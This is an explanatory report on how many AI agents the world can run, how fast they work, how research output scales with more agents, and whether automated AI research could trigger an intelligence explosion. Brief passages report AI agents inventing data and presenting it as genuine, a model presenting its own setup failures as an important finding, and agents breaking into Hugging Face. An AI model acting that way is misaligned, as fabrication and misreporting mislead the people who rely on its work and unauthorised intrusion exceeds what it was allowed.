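Both warnings could be right, because one is about token use and the other is about revenue. Suppose customers use ten times as many tokens next year and each token costs a tenth as much. The chips would be ten times as busy, but the companies that own them would earn no extra revenue. A company could therefore run its data centres at full capacity and still fail to repay its loans.

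A glut of this kind would do little to slow growth in the number of agents at first, since cheap tokens encourage people to run more of them. It would slow growth later, when lenders refused to finance more chips. Epoch AI expected a shortage to raise the price of the largest models and push everyday users towards smaller ones, which need fewer chips per agent. There could then be more agents in total but fewer running on frontier models.

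### How earlier forecasts have done

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly all groups had underestimated AI progress. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, were the furthest off. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd had been more optimistic than most about AI progress, but he too underestimated it on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. He predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

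Todd's examples concern revenue and test scores. The best-documented forecast of agent numbers comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research. A supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), predicts how much hardware the world and the leading company will have. Several of these predictions can now be checked.

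| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI computing power, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | about 21 million |
| Power needed for AI data centres, 2025 | 15 gigawatts | about 30 gigawatts |
| AI data centre spending, 2026 | $600 billion | $156 billion in the first quarter |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $50 billion | $65 billion by October |
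| Leading company's compute costs, 2026 | $40 billion | nearly $10 billion in the third quarter |

The figure of 21 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 is an estimate based on Nvidia's sales. By then Nvidia had sold 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, and these made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated that the total tripled during 2025, whereas Dean had expected it to roughly double. If sales then grew 2.5-fold in 2026, the world would end that year with about 56 million H100-equivalents, compared with Dean's forecast of 40 million.

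Dean's power forecast was the furthest off. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's AI power capacity was comparable to New York State's peak use of around 30 gigawatts. Dean had not expected that much until the end of 2026. The extra chips explain only a small part of the difference, so the rest must come from higher power use per chip or a different way of counting.

The spending figure is from Stewart and covers capital spending by the large cloud companies, some of which is unrelated to AI. At the first quarter's rate, it would total about $624 billion for the year. Both company outcomes in the table are Anthropic's, but Dean assumed for illustration that OpenAI would lead. OpenAI's revenue was about $40 billion in October. The wider scenario was less accurate about the stock market, which it predicted would rise 30% in 2026.

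*Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series, also forecast hardware well. Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster of about 2026 to have the computing power of a million H100s and to use around a gigawatt. Colossus 2 has 1.5 million, and Epoch AI describes today's largest data centres as approaching a gigawatt. His forecast of about $500 billion in total AI investment for 2026 also looks slightly low.

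Aschenbrenner and Dean also estimated how many automated researchers this hardware would run. Aschenbrenner thought the chips of 2027 might run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, or a million copies working at about 100 times human speed. He thought better algorithms might allow 100 million copies to work at 100 times human speed soon after AI could automate AI research. Dean was more cautious and expected the leading company to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027.

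Dean assumed that the leading company might design its own chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model with 10 trillion weights would take up 5 terabytes. Dean set some of the rest aside for other purposes, which left 11 terabytes for the text of 440 sessions of 20,000 tokens each. A thousand of these chips could therefore run 440,000 copies of the model, each at 45 tokens a second. If the company instead split the model across groups of ten chips, with only ten sessions per group, the thousand chips would run 1,000 copies, each at 1,350 tokens a second. Dean guessed that the company would choose something between these extremes.

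The number of copies looks realistic. Dean gave the million copies about 6% of the leading company's computing power, or roughly one H100-equivalent per copy. Li and Bye's estimates for today's frontier models imply 0.4 to 2 agents per H100-equivalent. If the leading company has 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, as Dean expects, it could run a million agents without a large improvement in efficiency.

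Far fewer agents can run at once if each works at 50 times human speed. Dean relied on the new chip to make up some of the loss, and on a model that would shrink from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming vastly more capable. That shrinking depends on AI researchers making very fast progress on algorithms, so the forecast assumes much of the acceleration that the agents are supposed to cause. Dean described this part of the supplement as far more dependent on the scenario than the hardware forecasts were. As of October 2026, frontier models could not yet automate AI research, according to Epoch AI's InnovationEval.

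Dean's first quarterly figure for this workforce, for January to March 2027, is 300,000 copies, each writing about 230 tokens a second. Outsiders could check it only if the leading company disclosed how many agents it runs on its own research and how fast they write.

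## How much faster than a person does an AI agent think and work?

Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest AI models of late 2026, writes about 30 times as fast as a person talks. Agents have less of a speed advantage on whole jobs because they write a great deal before they answer, wait for software and experiments to run, and make mistakes that people have to fix. In experiments that timed AI and people on the same work, results ranged from agents finishing more than eight times faster to programmers working more slowly when they used AI.

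### How to calculate a thinking speed

A model's thinking speed is its words per second divided by a person's. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts the model's output at 103 tokens a second, or about 77 words a second, on its highest effort setting. A person speaking at 150 words a minute produces 2.5 words a second, so the model is 31 times as fast.

The choice of human rate can change the answer severalfold. Dean equates 500 words a second with 50 times human thinking speed, which implies that people think at ten words a second, or 600 a minute. A model producing 500 words a second would be 200 times as fast as human speech. It would be 79 times as fast as human thought under Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that people think at 380 words a minute.

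Anthropic's customers can pay double for a "Fast mode" that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Some other models are much faster. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed Mercury 2, from Inception Labs, at 939 tokens a second and HyperNova 60B at 436, though neither was among the most capable models.

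| Model | Words a second | Multiple of 10 words a second (Dean) | Multiple of 380 words a minute (Epoch AI) | Multiple of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77 | 8 | 12 | 31 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Fast mode | up to 190 | 19 | 30 | 77 |
| *AI 2027* forecast for the end of 2027 | 500 | 50 | 79 | 200 |
| Mercury 2 | 700 | 70 | 111 | 280 |

The Fast mode row assumes that customers get the full 2.5-fold gain over 103 tokens a second. Mercury 2 already generates text faster than the models in Dean's forecast, but that forecast was for a million copies of a superintelligent system.

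None of these human rates measures thought directly. People solve some problems without putting anything into words, and models write out steps that an expert would skip. It may be fairer to compare the time each needs for the same task. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At 103 tokens a second, an agent would need between 16 minutes and 2.7 hours to write that many, so it would be somewhere between 3.7 times as fast as the person and 2.7 times as slow. This comparison is rough because it combines one model's token use with another model's speed, but it shows that an agent that writes faster than a person can still take longer to finish a task if it needs more words.

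### Why faster agents mean fewer agents

An operator can make each agent faster by running fewer agents on the same chips. But each read of the model's weights then serves fewer agents, so the chips' total output can fall.

In Epoch AI's idealised model, a GB200 rack reads 576 terabytes a second, so it needs 0.87 milliseconds to read the 500 gigabytes of weights in Kimi K2.6. Reading a short session's stored results adds about 0.0005 milliseconds. With B sessions running, the rack therefore takes about 868 + 0.5B milliseconds to write 1,000 tokens for every session. Above about 870 sessions, calculation takes longer than reading from memory, and the time becomes 1.5B milliseconds. These formulas give the following speeds.

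| Sessions at once | Tokens a second for each | Tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 5,000 | 133 | 667,000 |
| 19,000 | 35 | 667,000 |

In the lower part of the table, the operator can run fewer agents at higher speed without reducing the rack's total output. The rack can serve 19,000 agents at 35 tokens a second each, or 870 agents at 770. In the upper part, cutting the number of agents from 870 to one makes the remaining agent only 1.5 times as fast and wastes nearly all of the rack's capacity.

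Real racks are slower. Epoch AI fitted its model to benchmark results and found that the hardware achieved about 65% of its stated calculation speed and 30% of its stated memory speed, and lost another 5 milliseconds on every token to communication and other delays. With those corrections, a lone session would get roughly 130 tokens a second instead of 1,150. The fixed delay would take up most of the time spent on each token, and an operator can't reduce it by serving fewer customers at once.

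Developers can partly get around this with speculative decoding. A small, fast model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the predictions are right, the large model produces several tokens while reading its weights only once. Epoch AI reports that the best versions triple the writing speed for a fixed number of sessions, which would bring the lone session to nearly 400 tokens a second. The gain disappears once the processors are fully occupied, because checking the predictions takes extra calculation.

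In published Vera Rubin tests that Nexithon Technologies described, making each request five times as fast cut total output by 98%, from about 49,000 tokens a second to about 800, so each token needed about 60 times as much hardware time. Anthropic charges only double for up to 2.5 times the speed. This may be possible because its standard service shares each chip among many customers, and at that level of sharing, extra speed reduces total output relatively little, although a company's prices don't have to follow its costs.

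Dean's choice between 440,000 slow copies and 1,000 fast ones follows the same logic. With the slow copies, each chip has to read 16 terabytes for every round of tokens, at 720 terabytes a second. With the fast ones, a group of ten chips reads only 5.3 terabytes a round, at a combined rate ten times as high. Across a thousand chips, the fast copies each run 30 times faster, but total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. Dean still expected developers to lean towards speed from 2028, because he thought extra copies would add less and less.

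We therefore can't simply multiply an estimate of how many agents the world could run by an estimate of how fast they could think. Epoch AI's estimate, for example, assumed 35 tokens a second. At that speed, agents write about ten times as fast as people speak and, by Dean's measure, less than three times as fast as people think.

### Fast writers can be slow workers

Fable 5.2 was among the slowest of 73 comparable models when Artificial Analysis timed them on the tasks in its Intelligence Index. It had the highest score of any model but took 44.1 minutes per task, 3.4 times the median of 12.9. It took longer because it wrote more, producing 275 million tokens over the whole index, 3.8 times the median of 73 million.

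Much of that text is reasoning. The model took 232 seconds to produce the first token of its answer. If it wrote at its usual speed throughout, it produced about 24,000 tokens of reasoning first, or about 18,000 words. Developers and users can use a gain in thinking speed for longer reasoning, so a faster model may give better answers but no sooner.

A newer model can also finish sooner because it takes a shorter route. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether agents can operate a computer as a person would, at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations of how long the work would take. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. OpenAI also rewrote parts of the harness to speed up computer use. Together, the new model and harness completed tasks 1.9 times as fast on Mind2Web, a test of browsing websites. These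 figures compare AI systems with each other. Measuring how much faster or slower the agents were than a person would require times for people on the same tasks.

Agents also spend much of a session waiting for their tools. In the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis collected, the median request had 142,000 tokens of input but only 444 tokens of output. A model writing 103 tokens a second finishes 444 tokens in 4.3 seconds, and the agent then waits for the tool's result.

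Suppose the tool takes five seconds, so a full turn takes 9.3 seconds. If the customer pays double for a model that writes 2.5 times as fast, the writing takes 1.7 seconds and the turn takes 6.7 seconds, so the agent works only 1.4 times as fast.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about processors in 1967. A faster part speeds up a job only to the extent that the job depends on that part. If w is the share of a project's time that goes on waiting and s is the factor by which everything else gets faster, then

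speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

Suppose a person spends 20 days of a 100-day project waiting for experiments or for other people. A worker who thinks 50 times as fast would do the other 80 days of work in 1.6 days, so the project would take 21.6 days, about 4.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast thinker would still have to wait the 20 days, so the project could go at most five times as fast.

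| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 8 times as fast | 50 times as fast | 200 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.9 | 14.5 | 18.3 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.3 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The choice of human rate matters much less here than it did for thinking speed. If 20% of the 100-day project is spent waiting, counting a model as 200 times as fast as a person instead of 50 times only reduces the estimate from 21.6 days to 20.4. The share of time spent waiting matters far more, and it is harder to find out. It varies by field, since a biologist has to wait for cells to grow and a mathematician may wait for almost nothing.

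Much of the waiting in AI research is for experiments that need chips. In Dean's forecast, the leading company gives 35% of its compute to research experiments by late 2027 and only 6% to running the agents that do the research. Dean doesn't give the agents more because that would leave too few chips for their experiments. In the forecast for early 2027, 300,000 copies write at about 17 times Dean's figure for human thinking speed, but research moves only four times as fast as it would without AI. Part of the gap arises because the agents at that stage surpass people at coding but not at research as a whole.

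Amdahl's law can be too pessimistic because it treats the waiting as fixed. An agent that thinks quickly has time to plan smaller experiments, start several at once, or predict a result and begin the next step before the result arrives. It might spend an hour reasoning to avoid a day-long experiment. People do all of this too, but it takes them longer. The limit in the table therefore applies to a project done the same way as before, and a fast worker would probably reorganise it.

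The law can also be too optimistic, because people do some of their waiting outside working hours. A researcher who starts a twelve-hour experiment at six in the evening can look at the results after breakfast and has lost almost no working time. An agent that could have worked through the night loses the full twelve hours, unless it has something else to do. On the other hand, an agent can work without stopping. A 40-hour job fills a person's working week, but an agent working at the same pace would finish it in under two days.

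### Agents and people on the same tasks

For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) hired 48 people to do 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, writing, design and similar work, recorded how they did them, and gave the same tasks to several agent systems. The agents took 88% less time, which makes them more than eight times as fast, and cost at least 90% less, but they succeeded much less often. Some invented data when they could not read a file they had been given, then presented the result as genuine. A person who relied on that work would have to find the invented data and redo the task, and the eightfold figure doesn't include that time.

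When people work alongside AI, the time they spend checking its work counts towards how long a task takes. Becker, Rush, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial in which 16 programmers listed 246 real tasks, of about two hours each, on large software projects they knew well. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected the tools to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. They accepted less than half of the code the AI suggested, so much of the time they spent asking for code, waiting for it and reading it was wasted.

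The trial tested early-2025 tools with experts working on familiar code, where an assistant can help least. In February 2026, METR reported on a second experiment with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, but both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which removed some of the tasks where it helped most. Within a year, AI had probably gone from slowing programmers down to speeding them up, but even an 18% saving makes a person only 1.2 times as fast.

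Both METR experiments measured people using AI rather than agents working alone, and neither covers the models of late 2026. For those models, there is better evidence on rework than on time. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards for an employee's work. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. If a person had submitted the work, Epoch AI would have rejected every task or sent it back for revision.

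Some of the mistakes would have taken a while to find. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on tokens that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. To catch this, a reviewer would have to look into how the experiment was set up, which takes longer than reading the conclusion. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement. The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet the employee standard either, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

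Review and correction limit working speed like any other wait. Suppose an agent does an hour-long job in six minutes, and a person then needs half an hour to check and repair the work. The job takes 36 minutes, which is about 1.7 times as fast as a person alone. If the agent did its part in one minute, the job would still take 31 minutes. Making the agent more reliable would help far more than making it faster. If its work were reliable enough to need only five minutes of checking, the six-minute agent's job would take 11 minutes, more than five times as fast as a person alone.

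This has already happened with one task at Epoch AI. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and the staff now leave part of that job to AI.

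## Do a million agents do the work of a million people?

A million AI agents would probably do far less than a million times as much research as one agent, because they would duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results. A million people would have the same problem. Agents may be easier to coordinate than people, but copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and overlook the same mistakes.

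Li and Bye's conversion of agents into full-time employees counts only hours, so it doesn't account for duplicated work. An agent that spends an hour rediscovering what another agent found that morning adds as much to their total as one that spends it finding something new.

### Why research labour doesn't add up

A manufacturer that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods by doing everything twice. Research is different, as Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), written for Epoch AI. If two teams make the same discovery, the second copy is almost worthless. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and then combine the results.

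Some tasks also have to wait for others. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai 2026) simulates groups of agents working through a network of steps. A typical network has about 723 steps in 17 layers. Each step builds on at least one step in the layer above, and steps take longer further down, from 1 unit of time at the top to 10 at the bottom. These settings imply roughly 3,000 units of work in total, with about 94 in the longest chain of dependent steps. Even with an agent for every step, a group could therefore finish only about 30 times as fast as one agent. Amdahl's law limits a single fast worker in much the same way.

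Chai fitted parts of the simulation to two real searches for better training recipes, one for a language model and one for an image generator. In both, the best recipe lay more than 90% of the way down the network. A team that tried hundreds of first steps at once would still have had to follow a long chain of steps to reach it.

Trying several directions improves the odds. In the simulation, about one network in six contains a recipe close to the top score, so a team that fully explored ten networks independently would have an 84% chance of finding at least one such recipe. But ten copies of a model may all start in the same unpromising direction. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have made faster progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* likewise points out that AI researchers could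 each match or beat any human researcher and still do worse as a group, because their ideas are too alike. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan worries that human researchers' ideas could also become too alike if they all use similar models.

The team also has to combine its results. If each of a thousand agents writes a 1,000-token summary for the others, every agent has a million tokens to read, which is as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can take in at once. A bigger team needs coordinators that summarise the summaries, and each round loses some detail. Someone then has to check the work, and a person who needs five minutes per result can keep up with only 12 agents that each finish one result an hour.

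### How much each extra agent adds

Economists often describe these losses with an exponent, λ (lambda). If S researchers work at the same time, their output is proportional to S^λ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats λ as a penalty for working in parallel and assumes it is at most 1. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much, but if λ is 0.5, it takes a hundred times as many to produce ten times as much.

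| λ | 10 researchers | 100 researchers | 1 million researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 25 | 16,000 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 63 |

The table gives output as a multiple of what one researcher produces alone.

Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 475* that the philosopher Toby Ord has estimated λ for swarms of AI agents. Ord found that using ten times as many agents achieves as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. In one example, a swarm of four agents needed twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same result. Each of the four wrote half as many tokens as the single agent would, so in theory the swarm could finish in half the time. Ord concluded that the main reason to use a swarm is to save time.

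The estimate may be too low for very long jobs, because a lone agent also loses detail on them, as a swarm does when its members exchange summaries. Once the agent's text exceeds what the model can take in, the harness has to replace earlier parts with a summary. Extending the estimate to a million agents is much riskier. In Forethought's account, a fast-growing population of AI researchers might do the easily divided tasks first, in which case λ would fall as the population grew.

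Human teams also have a λ, and Clark notes that swarms seem to behave much like them. If λ were 0.5 for both, a million of either would produce a thousand times as much as one. The million agents would then match the million people if each agent were as good a researcher as each person. The agents would produce more than the people if they coordinated more easily, and less if their ideas were more alike.

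A low λ also makes speed more valuable than numbers. In Epoch AI's idealised model, a rack of chips produces as many tokens with 870 agents as with 19,000 agents that each run 22 times slower. At a λ of 0.5, the smaller, faster team would do about 4.7 times as much research, provided that thinking was what limited the research.

### A ceiling on useful agents

With any fixed λ above zero, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could do this within ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds.

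Trammell's model therefore adds a second quantity, parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide, coordinate and combine their work. Effective research input is the smaller of the research input available and the most that current parallelization technology can use. If a company has a million agents but can coordinate only 10,000 of them on a problem, it gets the work of 10,000. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is an example of technology that raises this limit.

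Trammell thinks the ceiling has seldom mattered so far, because a shortage of researchers usually limited progress first. Automated research could end that shortage, and the outcome in the model then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as effective research input, it never limits progress, and the conventional models of an intelligence explosion still hold. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology advances, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, there is no explosion, though progress may still be faster than before automation.

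As a rough illustration of the slower explosion, suppose the number of agents doubles every month and the ceiling on how many can do useful work doubles every two months. If the ceiling starts at 16 times the number of agents, the agents reach it after eight months. From then on, the number doing useful work doubles only every two months, however many more agents the company runs.

*Even after R&D is automated* doesn't estimate how long the delay would last. Trammell thinks there may be no delay, and stresses that hardly anyone has studied how fast the ceiling rises. Switching from people to agents could raise the ceiling a long way at once, because a new agent can start with the same weights and text as existing agents and read their code and experiment logs without years of training. More chips would also let the agents run more experiments in parallel, but shortening an experiment whose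 calculations have to run in order would take faster chips or some other technical advance.

People can be a ceiling too, if some research tasks still need them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the limit for a model in which AI can do a share α of the tasks and people must do the rest. With L people and unlimited computing power, research capacity cannot exceed

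L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

Here σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another, and the formula applies when σ is below 1. With σ at 0.5, for illustration, and AI able to do 90% of the tasks, a thousand people and any number of agents together have the capacity of at most 100,000 people. If AI can do 99% of the tasks, the limit rises to 10 million, and a company with a thousand people and a million agents would have too few agents to reach it.

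### What large teams of agents did in 2026

Teams of agents have done well at writing computer-checked proofs. In September, dozens of agents under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, then took on the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, finished a computer-checked version in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

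In both cases the agents could start from a human proof that mathematicians had already broken into smaller results. Once the team has fixed the exact statement of a result, one agent can prove it while others assume it and work on the results that depend on it. The computer accepts or rejects each proof, so nobody has to read thousands of pages to find the faulty ones. People still need to check that the statements mean what they should.

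Anthropic used a much larger team, of about 950 agents, to search DNA databases. In 21 hours they found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Together the agents worked for about 20,000 hours, which would take a full-time employee about ten years. A database search is easy to divide because each agent can take a different part. Finding out what an enzyme does is slower, and as of early October nobody knew what this one did.

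The novelty of the find is in dispute. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than the company suggested. In The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them. If Mestre is right that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, they did some of the hardest part of the work by deciding where to look.

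OpenAI went further and set agents to work on an unsolved problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can, and includes a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), the 10,000 agents took 88 hours, which is 880,000 agent-hours, or more than 400 years of full-time work.

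This result is also in dispute. Researchers at New York University and Anthropic alleged that OpenAI had used leaked research details, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026). VentureBeat reported that OpenAI could not rule out having benefited from a researcher's private data in Codex, its coding tool. The proof is correct either way, but if the agents started from someone else's key idea, the proof is weaker evidence that a swarm can find such ideas. OpenAI also used an internal model, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the number of agents and how much from a better model.

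| Task | Agents | Time | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, computer-checked | dozens | 11 days | one researcher in charge |
| Finite simple groups, computer-checked | dozens | 24 days | company staff directed the agents |
| DNA database search | about 950 | 21 hours | extent of guidance in dispute |
| Navier–Stokes problem | 10,000 | 88 hours | source of some ideas in dispute |

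The mathematical tasks were easy to check, and the DNA search was easy to divide. Much other work, including some of the staff tasks that Epoch AI gave to models, is neither easy to check nor easy to divide. AI research falls in between. Agents can test many changes to a training recipe at once and use a score to see which did best, but the tests take chips and time, and the next round of changes depends on the results.

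### Can a swarm be smarter than its members?

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents increases speed much more than intelligence. A swarm can get through many problems quickly, but Naam finds that on harder problems the gains from adding agents often shrink very fast and may stop. Models that predict an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains than the experiments show. Naam therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's AI models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless someone finds a much better way to divide those problems.

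One of Naam's figures comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. That would imply a λ of about 0.1. But this understates what the agents can do, because experiments also need their own chips, which more tokens cannot supply.

The gap between the experiments and the models grows enormously when Naam extends both to a billion agents. If every tenfold increase in agents adds the same gain, going from one agent to a billion adds nine times as much as going from one to ten. With a λ of 0.5, it would add more than 14,000 times as much. No experiment comes near a billion agents, so the conclusion depends heavily on which curve one extends. Naam acknowledges that the data are thin and could change.

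Ord had also hoped to find that swarms scale poorly, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely, but the estimates of λ were higher than he had hoped. Ord and Naam may disagree less than it seems, because they measure different things. Ord's λ compares a swarm with one agent that writes for longer, whereas Naam looks at whether the swarm can solve harder problems. Suppose a lone agent gains ten points on a test each time it uses ten times as many tokens. With a λ of 0.5, a swarm would need a hundred times as many agents to gain the same ten points. The swarm could save time, but it would use far more tokens than the lone agent for the same gain.

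Which measure matters more depends on what kind of work drives AI research. If progress comes mostly from a lot of fairly ordinary work, such as testing thousands of small changes, a λ of 0.5 would make a million agents extremely useful. If it depends on rare ideas that the model is very unlikely to have, Naam's argument is much stronger. The Navier–Stokes proof is the best evidence so far that a swarm can produce such ideas, but the dispute over its origins makes it hard to rely on.

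Today's swarms may also be poor evidence about later ones. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) noted that many multi-agent systems relied on elaborate prompts, and predicted that this would not last. Trammell expects developers to be able to make a team of agents more varied in its thinking than a human team of the same size, although today's copies are much less varied. The economist Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay on his blog, was unsure how much its argument matters while the models themselves keep improving so steadily.

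Evans and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of joining minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, rather than from better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand how they affected the whole economy, but the system of scribes could manage that economy. They expect AI to develop in the same way, as agents take on different roles, argue with one another and check each other.

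The experimental evidence from Evans and colleagues comes from inside single models. They found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write something like a debate among several points of view when working on hard problems, and that strengthening this debate made the answers more accurate. Developers had not trained the models to do this, but rewarding models only for correct answers produced more of it.

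The finding supports the idea that argument improves reasoning, but it gives weaker support for using large teams. If one model can hold the whole debate in its own text, a thousand agents may not be needed. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) objects that groups can make their members' thinking worse as well as better, so a society of agents could just as easily get worse as it grows. Agents have already worked together in ways nobody wanted, as when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

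Evans and colleagues can answer that how well a group works depends on how it is designed. They point out that effective human teams have hierarchy, specialists and organised disagreement, whereas today's reasoning models produce a single conversation. They add that AI developers have used almost none of the research on how to run a team, and they want as much effort to go into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. If they are right about design, their case depends on how quickly developers learn to organise large numbers of agents, and so does Trammell's ceiling.

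Trammell proposes measuring this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently. Researchers would look for the size at which extra agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way, and test how far better coordination tools raise that size. They would have to distinguish the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding improvements as the easy ones run out.

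## Could AI agents speed up their own improvement until progress explodes?

They might, because once agents do the research that improves AI, each improvement lets the same chips do more research. Progress accelerates if that gain outweighs the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement, and slows if it doesn't. Published estimates are close to the threshold between the two, with most central estimates on the side of acceleration. But those estimates are based on years when developers' stocks of chips were growing fast, and a shortage of chips for experiments could cause progress to slow instead.

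Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that governments should prepare now for such an explosion. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper focuses on software because a better model can join the research almost as soon as it exists, whereas better chips depend on factories that take years to build.

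Many people call this process "recursive self-improvement", but METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) points out that some use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate. Recursive self-improvement has already begun by the looser definition.

### One round of the loop

Suppose a company's agents can do all of its AI research. No company has got this far, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that an AI that designs its own successor does not exist yet and is not inevitable. An agent would think of a change to the way the company trains its models, write the code, test the change on a small model and keep it if the result was better. Once the agents had collected enough good changes, the company would train a new model with these changes.

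If the new model needs half as much computing power for the same work, chips that ran a million agents can run two million. The company could instead use the gain to train a more capable model. It would still have a million agents, but they would notice things the old ones missed. Either way, the company would start the next round of research with more agents or more capable ones.

Whether the next round is also shorter depends on how hard the next improvement is to find. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a toy model that starts with one AI writing one research paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs.

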